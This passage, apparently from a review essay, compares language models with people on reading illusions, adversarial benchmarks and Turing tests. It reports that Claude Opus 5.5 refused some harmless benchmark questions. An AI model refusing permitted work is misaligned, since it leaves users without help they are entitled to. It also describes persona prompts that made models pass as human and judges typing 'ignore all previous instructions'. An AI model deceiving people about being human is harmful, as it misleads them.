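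This is a reason to be wary of tests that use very odd sentences and no human baseline. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) criticizes a 2025 study by Murphy and colleagues on similar grounds. That study tested frontier models with prompts such as one about "glart", an invented word for both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. Failing such a test is weak evidence that a model will misread ordinary messages.

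Comparative illusions also seem to be difficult for reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on illusions such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did" and on ordinary comparisons ending in "than boys did". The model wrote much longer chains of reasoning about the illusions. People also read the illusions more slowly than ordinary comparisons. The longer chains do not show whether the model was fooled, because working through a problem it had noticed would also take more words.

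In the Moses illusion, people miss a false assumption in a question. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), early or smaller language models often gave the same answer, apparently because they matched the question to a familiar pattern without checking its details. A pharmacist could make the same mistake if a customer asked for "more hydralazine for my itching" and the pharmacist refilled it without noticing that hydralazine is a blood pressure drug.

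People are more likely to notice a wrong word in a question when it is less similar to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used this to test ChatGPT and a smaller model, Vicuna, with questions that called Snoopy a cat or a mouse instead of a dog. ChatGPT reported more errors when Snoopy was called a cat than when the question was correct, so it caught at least some of the closer substitutions. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on similar questions, such as where whales have their gills, and on trick puzzles. It concluded that the human-like errors of earlier models had disappeared in GPT-4. No more recent experiment appears to have given questions containing a false detail to both people and reasoning models.

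### Garden paths and reasoning models

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one interpretation and then forces them to abandon it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first assume that the man hunted the deer. Then they reach "ran", which needs "the deer" as its subject.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed people such sentences one word at a time, at half a second per word, then gave them five seconds to answer a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?". People got 37% of these questions right, compared with 95% of simple ones, such as whether the deer ran into the woods. The best model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, scored 78%.

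People and models found many of the same sentences difficult. Both did better on "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" when "the deer" was replaced with "the child", since men rarely hunt children. For people, this change mattered more than word order. Many still answered "yes" when asked whether the man hunted the deer, even after reading the clearer version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". That is a reasonable guess, since the sentence doesn't specify what he hunted. The researchers counted "no" as correct but acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily".

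In a larger experiment, the same team tested 31 models, including GPT-5, on seven kinds of difficult sentence (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*). The first four kinds in the table are garden paths. The last column shows how many points GPT-5 gained or lost when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

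| Example | Question (expected answer) | People | GPT-5, low effort | Change with high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13.3% | 32% | +55 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? (No) | 18.5% | 45% | +36 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? (No) | 29.7% | 45% | +47 |
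| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 41.7% | 65% | +29 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? (Yes) | 28.0% | 83% | −1 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32.3% | 98% | 0 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 36.9% | 100% | −1 |

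GPT-5 had little trouble with the last two kinds of sentence, which mainly strain memory. With low reasoning effort, it did much worse on garden-path sentences, where a reader has to discard a first interpretation. More reasoning removed most of these errors and raised its overall score to 88.9%. Reasoning did not help every model and made some of the smallest ones worse.

Each difficult sentence had an easier partner, which in some cases, such as the two versions about the deer, meant the same thing. The difference in accuracy between partners measures robustness. People and many models did worse on the difficult versions, but the strongest models did about equally well on both. On these sentences, the best models were therefore more robust than people reading under these conditions.

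People averaged 28% here, but they could not reread the sentence, and a late answer counted as wrong. In Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, looking back at the text raised scores by 12 points, so people reading at their own pace would probably score well above 28%. The answer key may also have lowered everyone's scores, since a policeman who saw that the lights were off may well have seen the lights.

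Reasoning models can therefore handle several of the constructions that early models failed on, at least in English, including nested clauses and questions about who deceived whom. GPT-5 still misread about one in six sentences like the one about head injuries, however much it reasoned, and with little reasoning it misread about half of the garden-path sentences. GPT-5 was released in 2025, and there seem to be no similar comparisons between people and the frontier models of late 2026.

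Models may also miss contradictions in longer texts. *When Context Misleads* (2026) studied coherence illusions, in which people read smoothly past a contradiction in a story because the words fit the story's general topic. The study found evidence of the same effect in ten models trained on Dutch, using measures such as the probability each model assigned to the text. Yet the models' internal activity contained information about whether the story was coherent.

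## Tests built from easy questions that models got wrong

Garden-path sentences are hard for people too, so a model that misreads one is making a mistake that people also make. A failure looks worse when nearly anyone could have answered the question. In adversarial tests, researchers search for or choose items because they make a system fail. Since 2017, researchers have built such tests from questions that people find easy.

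### Three earlier tests

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs that systems had to answer questions about. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph contained the answer, John Elway, and the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". A leading system of the time changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

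Software wrote these sentences by swapping key words in the question for similar or opposite ones and attaching a false answer. Online workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the right answer, leaving up to five per question. The milder version of the test added one of these sentences, chosen at random, to each paragraph, while the harsher version added whichever one produced the worst answer. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one.

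| | Original paragraph | Random misleading sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models (average) | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People (majority of three) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

A random misleading sentence lowered the models' scores by 29 points and people's by 3. People lost 13 points in the harsher version, which scores the worst of several results, but Jia and Liang attribute much of this to ordinary slips, which count for more under that scoring. If five groups of readers each had an independent 93% chance of answering the same unaltered question correctly, all five would be right only about 70% of the time.

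The models erred by ignoring the important difference between the Champ Bowl and the Super Bowl. Jia and Liang call this overstability. It resembles the later failure of some models, which responded as if a misleading instruction had not changed their task.

Training has since almost closed the gap on this test. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained a small model partly on such items, and it gave exactly the right answer to 89.9% of the harsher questions and 90.7% of the ordinary ones. But learning to ignore one kind of distraction may not help with another. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 scored 14 points lower on multi-step questions when they came with four plausible but misleading paragraphs.

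In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) instead removed questions that were easy for the wrong reasons. Each question gives two candidates for a blank. For example, if Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, who had less time to get ready for school? Online workers wrote thousands of these questions, and the researchers kept those that had one clearly better answer and that at least two of three other workers answered correctly.

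Some of the questions had accidental clues. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks "because he found them exciting", so a model can work out what "them" refers to just by matching the positive words. To find such clues, the researchers converted each question into embeddings from RoBERTa and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these embeddings. They discarded questions that the classifiers usually got right, then repeated the process. On the remaining questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%, though the human score is again based on the majority vote of three people.

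That lead was brief. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2%, and treats the score as a sign of the test's weakness rather than of progress in common sense. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues measured 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, level with people, and 83.5% for GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off. While translating the test, they found that 89 of its 1,767 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Someone who guessed on those 89 and got every other question right would score about 97.5%.

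Adversarial selection, or keeping only the items that some model got wrong, is strictest in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). Online workers read a passage and wrote a sentence that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and they kept trying until a model chose the wrong label or they ran out of attempts. The test sets contain only items where other people confirmed that the model was wrong. In one example, the passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name, and the worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model chose a different label.

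In the first round, workers wrote sentences to fool BERT, which still gave about 70% of them the label the worker intended. Other people confirmed that it was wrong on 18%. BERT scored zero on the test set because the set contained only these confirmed errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same two standard datasets, scored 48% on it, where guessing would give 33%. Much of the first round's difficulty was therefore specific to BERT, although both models scored below chance on the later rounds.

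Later models did better on the test but did not master it. *ST-MoE* (2022) reports that a model trained on the task scored 74.7% on the third and hardest round, up from a previous best of 53.4%. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that six general-purpose models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, all scored 70% or lower. These were base models, so their scores don't show how today's chatbots or reasoning models would do. Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest model's mistakes on an ordinary inference test and found some room for interpretation in every one.

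### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

Kelly and colleagues at Google released *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. They used social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes to draw up a list of basic skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule and recognising sarcasm. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, and expanded each one into a family of similar questions.

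| Step | Rule for keeping a question | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Write seeds | At least one of five models made an error in four attempts | 321 seeds |
| Write four variants of each seed | At least one of seven models failed each variant | 315 families |
| Test people on the seeds | At least three of four people answered correctly | 251 families |
| Audit the questions | No serious ambiguity, wrong answer key or unfaithful variants | 136 families |
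| Drop one variant per family | Usually a flawed variant or the one models found easiest | 136 families of four |

The panel of five included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers also wanted each seed to have "Shock Value", meaning that it would seem absurd for an advanced model to fail it.

This selection is much weaker than the one in *Adversarial NLI* because a question needed only one wrong answer in 20 attempts (four by each of five models) to qualify. If every model had a 95% chance of being right on each attempt, the question would still qualify about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which helped to select the seeds, later scored about 84% on the finished test, while BERT had scored zero on the questions chosen from its own errors. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions,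 so the researchers could not have selected questions to defeat those models.

Because these questions were chosen from ones that models got wrong, a score on them does not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, avoided this problem by testing every combination in a fixed design. They asked seven open-weight models whether an item was in a short list, such as whether "apple" is in a list of four fruits, and varied the wording, the items and their order. The models averaged 98.6% over about 60 million questions. These older models, with as few as 3 billion parameters, did about as well on unselected easy questions as the newest models did on the selected ones.

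The models' errors were failures of robustness, since reordering a list doesn't change what is in it. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" was not among hearts, clubs and spades, but got it wrong when the last two suits were swapped. Hergert and colleagues did not test people, who would presumably also make some mistakes over a million such questions.

### One attempt or sixteen

Kelly and colleagues gave each model six attempts at every question. The table shows the five best models and four others. Family pass^4 requires 16 correct answers, four to each of the four questions in a family.

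| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Maths and symbols | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
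| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

(The last four columns are also family pass^4.)

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt (pass@1), but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29 points behind on family pass^4. About 4 of those 29 points come from Claude refusing to answer some harmless questions, which counts as failure.

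Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. The rest came from questions that the model got right in some attempts but not others.

When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. The model could be sensitive to slight rewording, but the question it failed may also be harder than the rest, because the variants don't strictly preserve meaning. In one family, the questions ask for the colour of the second letter of each word, the third letter, every vowel and the second consonant, each with its own picture. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was difficult for models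 in general.

More reasoning raised many of the scores. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 74.3% to 92.4% on family pass^4, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. Gemini 4 Neon did equally well at both settings. The gain depended heavily on the type of question. Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Writing out the steps helps a model sort a list correctly, but helps much less when the model has misjudged how many keys are on a ring.

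### How much of this concerns language

Most of the errors have little to do with language. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. People only spot-checked its classifications, but Gemini 4 Carbon attributed nearly the same share to vision when it repeated the analysis.

The nine best models did better on text alone. Their family pass^4 was 83% to 97% on the 57 of 136 families without images, and 64% to 89% on families with images. Many of the text questions test sorting, arithmetic or the manipulation of letters, so even the text-only score is a rough measure of how well models handle written tasks.

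The "Reasoning and Language" category sounds closer to the subject, but it has only 18 families, some with images. Only three concern implied meaning, such as recognising sarcasm or the practical point of a remark. Each family is worth 5.6 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9%, equivalent to 16 of the 18 families, with a 95% interval from 72% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra on its lowest reasoning setting got the same score, so they may all be failing the same two families. The category is too small to rank the leading models, let alone measure a gap between them and people.

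In 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered a more familiar version of the question. It might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accept a false premise. These errors are the test's clearest evidence of a weakness in reading, and they match the way earlier models treated altered maths problems. They were rare, occurring in around 440 of nearly 59,000 attempts (less than 1%), although only some of the questions were designed to prompt them.

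People make this mistake too, as the Moses illusion shows. One candidate question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty. The test keeps only questions that at least three of four people answer correctly, so it excludes this one and others on which most people make the same mistake as the models.

### What the human scores can support

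People could use only a scratchpad, with no calculators, web search or AI, and had no time limit. They typically spent about a minute and a half on each question. Kelly and colleagues do not report how many people took part, who they were or what they were paid.

Individual people answered the 315 candidate seeds correctly 80.3% of the time, and the reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to human error. Accuracy was 90.8% on the 136 seeds in the finished test, partly because a seed was kept only if at least three of its four human answers were correct. That rule guaranteed an average of at least 75%.

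The effect would appear even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose every person had an 80.3% chance of answering each one correctly. Some questions would get three or four correct answers by luck. If the researchers kept only those questions, people's accuracy would appear to be about 88%. The 251 seeds that actually passed the rule averaged 90.8%, and the audit that removed another 115 left the average unchanged. Four new people would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the final seeds.

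Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single attempt than the human participants, who scored 90.8%. The participants saw only the seeds, while the models' scores include the variants, but the leading models scored about the same on both. The best models are therefore more accurate than the participants on one attempt at these supposedly easy questions, though this comparison doesn't measure robustness.

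Comparing robustness would have required giving people the variants too. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and their errors were independent, they would get all four questions in one family right 68% of the time (0.908⁴), and all 16 answers in the models' test right only about 21% of the time.

But one person's errors tend to cluster. If the variants are as hard for people as the seeds, the human family pass^4 could be at most 90.8%, the single-attempt figure. It would reach that figure if each person got every question in a family right or every question wrong.

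The human figure could therefore be anywhere from about 21% to 91%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is just above that range, but its margin of error is about 4 points. Sixteen of the other 17 models fall inside the range, so the data cannot show whether they are more or less reliable than people.

### Opposite difficulties

People and models had difficulty with different tasks. People scored lowest on maths and symbols (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and highest on vision (84%). The models' accuracy on a single attempt was highest on maths and symbols (98%) and lowest on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between the two orders of difficulty was −0.64, where −1 would mean an exact reversal. People made the most errors on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had trouble with counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the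 easiest skills for people.

The human percentages come from all 315 candidate seeds and the models' from the final 136, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. The five panel models showed the same order on all 315 candidates, so the later filtering probably did not cause the reversal.

However, the reversal may partly come from how the researchers found the seeds, because every seed had to make some model fail. A plain picture of overlapping objects can do that, but models are so good at symbolic tasks that a question one gets wrong may have to be fiddly, which makes it harder for people too. The reversal might be weaker on a random sample of everyday questions.

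Among the final seeds, the models did no better on questions that all four people had solved (89% on average) than on questions that one person had missed (93%). A tester therefore can't use how easily people solve a question to predict whether a model will solve it.

This makes any single ranking of people and models depend on the mix of questions. More questions about counting things in pictures would favour people, and more logic puzzles would favour models. The mix also affects how models rank against each other. Claude Fable 5.1 came 14th overall but scored slightly higher on reasoning and language (81.5%) than GPT-6.1 Sol (80.4%), which came sixth. A pharmacy that receives typed refill requests would learn more from the text results, while one that receives photographs of handwritten prescriptions should look first at the scores for reading text in images.

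## Turing tests and what they measure

Unlike the tests described so far, some of which have doubtful answer keys, a Turing test has no answer key. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, without knowing which is which, and then decides which is the person.

A machine can do a language task well and still fail a Turing test, because judges assess whether a reply seems human, not whether it is useful. Suppose a customer messages a pharmacy at two in the morning to ask whether hydroxyzine causes drowsiness. A correct, perfectly punctuated paragraph that arrived within a second would help the customer but reveal that a machine wrote it. The reply "umm think so?? ask dave tmrw" would pass for a person's even if a machine wrote it, but would be of little use to the customer.

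### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In its first form, an interrogator asks a man and a woman written questions and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

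Turing left many details open, including who the judges should be and whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or a human being. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) uses the most common modern version, in which two "witnesses", a machine and a human, each try to convince the judge, an ordinary person, that they are the human. Jones and Bergen note that if both witnesses had to pretend to be women, both would be lying, which would probably make the judge's task harder.

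The Turing test has no official pass mark. Later writers often say that a machine passes if judges correctly identify it no more than about 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard, which requires that a machine's win rate (how often judges pick it as the human) not be significantly below 50%. A machine with a win rate of 36% would pass by the first standard and, given enough games, fail by the second.

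In many experiments, the judge talks to only one partner, either a person or a model, instead of comparing one of each. Over 1.5 million people had two-minute chats of this kind in the online game "Human or Not?". According to *Who are you?*, players who met a model identified it correctly in only 60% of games. Jones and Bergen had earlier found, in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games when it had its best prompt, but took real people for humans in only 66%. Such scores depend on how suspicious the judges are, since a judge who calls every partner a machine will be right about every machine and wrong about every person. If judges instead have to choose which of two partners is human, those who cannot tell them apart will be right half of the time, however suspicious they are.

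### A thousand short games

For their three-party test, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

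The machine was one of three language models or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had failed to recognise even ELIZA, a 50% win rate for a modern model would have shown only that they were guessing.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

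| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against online workers | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 21% |

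Both models passed by Jones and Bergen's standard in both groups when given the persona prompt. With the minimal prompt, both failed against students, and their win rates against online workers were below 50%, but not by enough to rule out chance. That is partly due to sample size, because with about 70 games per model, a machine can "pass" by this standard even if judges are somewhat better than chance at spotting it.

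Judges chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human nearly three times as often as they chose the real person. Something in the conversations misled them, and a judge who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen accept that, in one sense, a model so unlike real people has failed a test of indistinguishability. In their explanation, judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if told to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old.

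The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. This is a large effect of wording, but it does not show a lack of robustness, because the two prompts ask for different behaviour. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out how to do so.

Students were better judges than online workers, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life or the latest slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the other student 69% of the time.

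To test longer conversations, Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with 205 new online workers and 396 games that lasted exactly 15 minutes each. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

| Machine | Wins in 15-minute games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 84 of 151 | 56% |
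| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 17% |

Both language models passed again. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the shorter games and ELIZA's fell from 27%, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Either drop could be due to chance, and LLaMa's win rate did not fall below 50%.

### What gave the machines away

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included the kind of question Turing had imagined, on subjects such as mathematics or chess.

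Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random characters or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

This may be because models' training data is full of people describing the weather or what it is like to be in love, which gives a model many humanlike continuations to draw on. Much less of the data shows how someone reacts when a stranger types "asdfgh" mid-chat, so the model may fall back on the habits of a helpful assistant. A jailbreak targets the prompt, which only the machine has. Jones and Bergen caution that few judges used these tactics and that those who did may have been better at the game. An unhumanlike reply to nonsense can also be sensible, so losing in this way may not be evidence of a robustness gap.

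Too much knowledge also gave models away. Judges most often explained their verdicts by style, such as a typo, or by how smoothly the conversation went, but they were more often right when they cited a witness's ignorance. One judge picked the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know". A model's training text covers far more subjects than any one person has read about, so to pass, the model has to give some answers that seem ignorant. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as people do, not by displaying their knowledge.

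Judges' expectations also explain some of ELIZA's wins. Several judges thought it was the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

### Tests that machines failed

Other three-party experiments have had very different results. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that earlier studies did not follow Turing's instructions. Their own experiment had no time limit and included the original game, in which a man imitates a woman, as a benchmark. Judges correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, as the machine in 36 of 37 games.

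Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, also from 2025, reports a similar result. Judges identified the machine in nine of ten games, each played over WhatsApp for about seven minutes. With so few games, this result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

In the third study, *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) compared a "simple" Turing test with an "enhanced" one, paying online workers to take part in one or the other. The researchers ran each version with and without a prompt that told the model to behave like a person, with typos, hesitation and slang.

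| | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One chat, always with a machine | Two chats, one with a person and one with a machine |
| Length | Two minutes | Five minutes |
| Pay | $0.50 | $0.50, plus $0.50 if the judge was right |
| Quiz on the instructions | No | Yes |
| Correct verdicts, with persona prompt | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Correct verdicts, without it | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |

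People did much better in the enhanced test, but the format, length, pay and quiz all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which changes mattered. The two percentages in each row also measure different things. In the simple test everyone's partner was a machine, so a judge who assumed that most strangers are people would score badly however well they could tell people from machines. That assumption didn't help in the enhanced test, because one of the two partners was always human.

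The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with about one billion parameters compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's test. With its persona prompt it won 9 of 31 enhanced games, a win rate of 29%, which is not far above ELIZA's. One more win would have met the standard often attributed to Turing, that interrogators identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. The result shows that a demanding test can expose a weak model, but it is little evidence about strong ones.

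Jones and Bergen suggest that machines did badly in the tests by Temtsin and colleagues and by Restrepo Echavarría because the models were older. That is probably part of the reason, but the persona prompt may also matter, since GPT-4.5 succeeded only when given one.

But the judges seem to have differed too. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 23% of verdicts favoured ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Only 1 verdict in 37 favoured GPT-4 Turbo in the untimed games, and 2 in 29 favoured the one-billion-parameter model when it had no persona. It is very unlikely that either model was easier to recognise than ELIZA, so Jones and Bergen's judges were probably less careful, less motivated or more rushed. ELIZA's unexpected rudeness may account for some of the difference.

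### Time, expertise and incentives

Rahimov and colleagues criticize Jones and Bergen's five-minute games for several reasons. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages compared with 14 in the enhanced test. Participants played eight rounds and switched between judging and answering, which could confuse them or lead them to expect every machine to behave like the last one. They also didn't have to pass a quiz and received no extra money for a correct verdict.

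The 15-minute games address the complaint about length fairly well, at least for chats of that length. Participants played four rounds instead of eight, though they still switched roles. Jones and Bergen have no comparable answer to the complaint about incentives, and they leave paying participants for accuracy to future work.

Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a win rate above 50% is itself a sign of a badly run test, because a machine should never be better than people at being human. That doesn't follow, because judges may consistently find one real person more convincing than another, and a machine that closely fits their expectations can beat most human witnesses in the same way. Better incentives might still help judges notice when their expectations are wrong.

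A Finnish test used much longer games and a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people completed games that had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. To keep their own ideas out of the persona, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. The prompt it wrote included instructions to use incomplete sentences, hesitate slightly, forget details and be occasionally inconsistent.

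The study scores the judges with an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if judges do no better than chance. A verdict given with the lowest level of confidence counted as undecided. At the end of the games, 17 verdicts were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, which gives a ratio of 0.03, so the model passed.

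With only 36 games, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and the upper end corresponds to judges being right 68% of the time. The experiment also had no weak machine such as ELIZA to show that these judges could recognise one. The games were long but contained little conversation, because everyone judged and answered at the same time and asked an average of only five questions each. A judge therefore saw less text than in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games.

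The prompt included the length of the human witness's answer, which a machine would not normally have. The model had to match it, so judges could not use length as a clue. Still, the result weakens Bergen's point that models cannot work out for themselves what would seem human, because GPT-5.2 could do so, at least when explicitly asked to write the instructions.

The judges' explanations show how their expectations misled them. In 23 of the 178 question-and-answer rounds, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Of those judgements, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history, such as memories and tastes. Questions about the known limits of language models may also have helped, but that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

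Expertise could mean knowledge of AI or knowledge of the subject under discussion. Evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of AI helps people detect machines. In the earlier test with GPT-4, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at it. In the three-party games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. The participants in both studies were ordinary people who reported their own knowledge, and professionals might do better.

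Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test with rock climbers in which the model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear on the rock, or about the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with the finding that questions about human experience rarely exposed a machine. Perhaps such questions work only when the judge has had the experience and knows what a real answer sounds like.

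In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no single Turing test to pass or fail. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation with an ordinary person and aggressive probing by an expert who knows where machines tend to be weak. Most of Jones and Bergen's games were closer to friendly conversation. Rapaport thinks a better question is whether any system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges.

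No published test from 2026 seems to pair AI experts with current models and pay the experts for correct verdicts. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) instead used group discussions among 17 people and 19 models, in which each participant judged whether others were human and was judged in turn. Both people and models still sometimes mistook a model for a human.

### Judges that are machines

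If people cannot tell a machine from a person, either the two write alike or the judges are missing the differences. Researchers can find out which by giving the same text to other judges.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various models 557 pairs of conversation transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. In each pair, the same judge had talked to one person and one machine, and the models had to say which witness was human.

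| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

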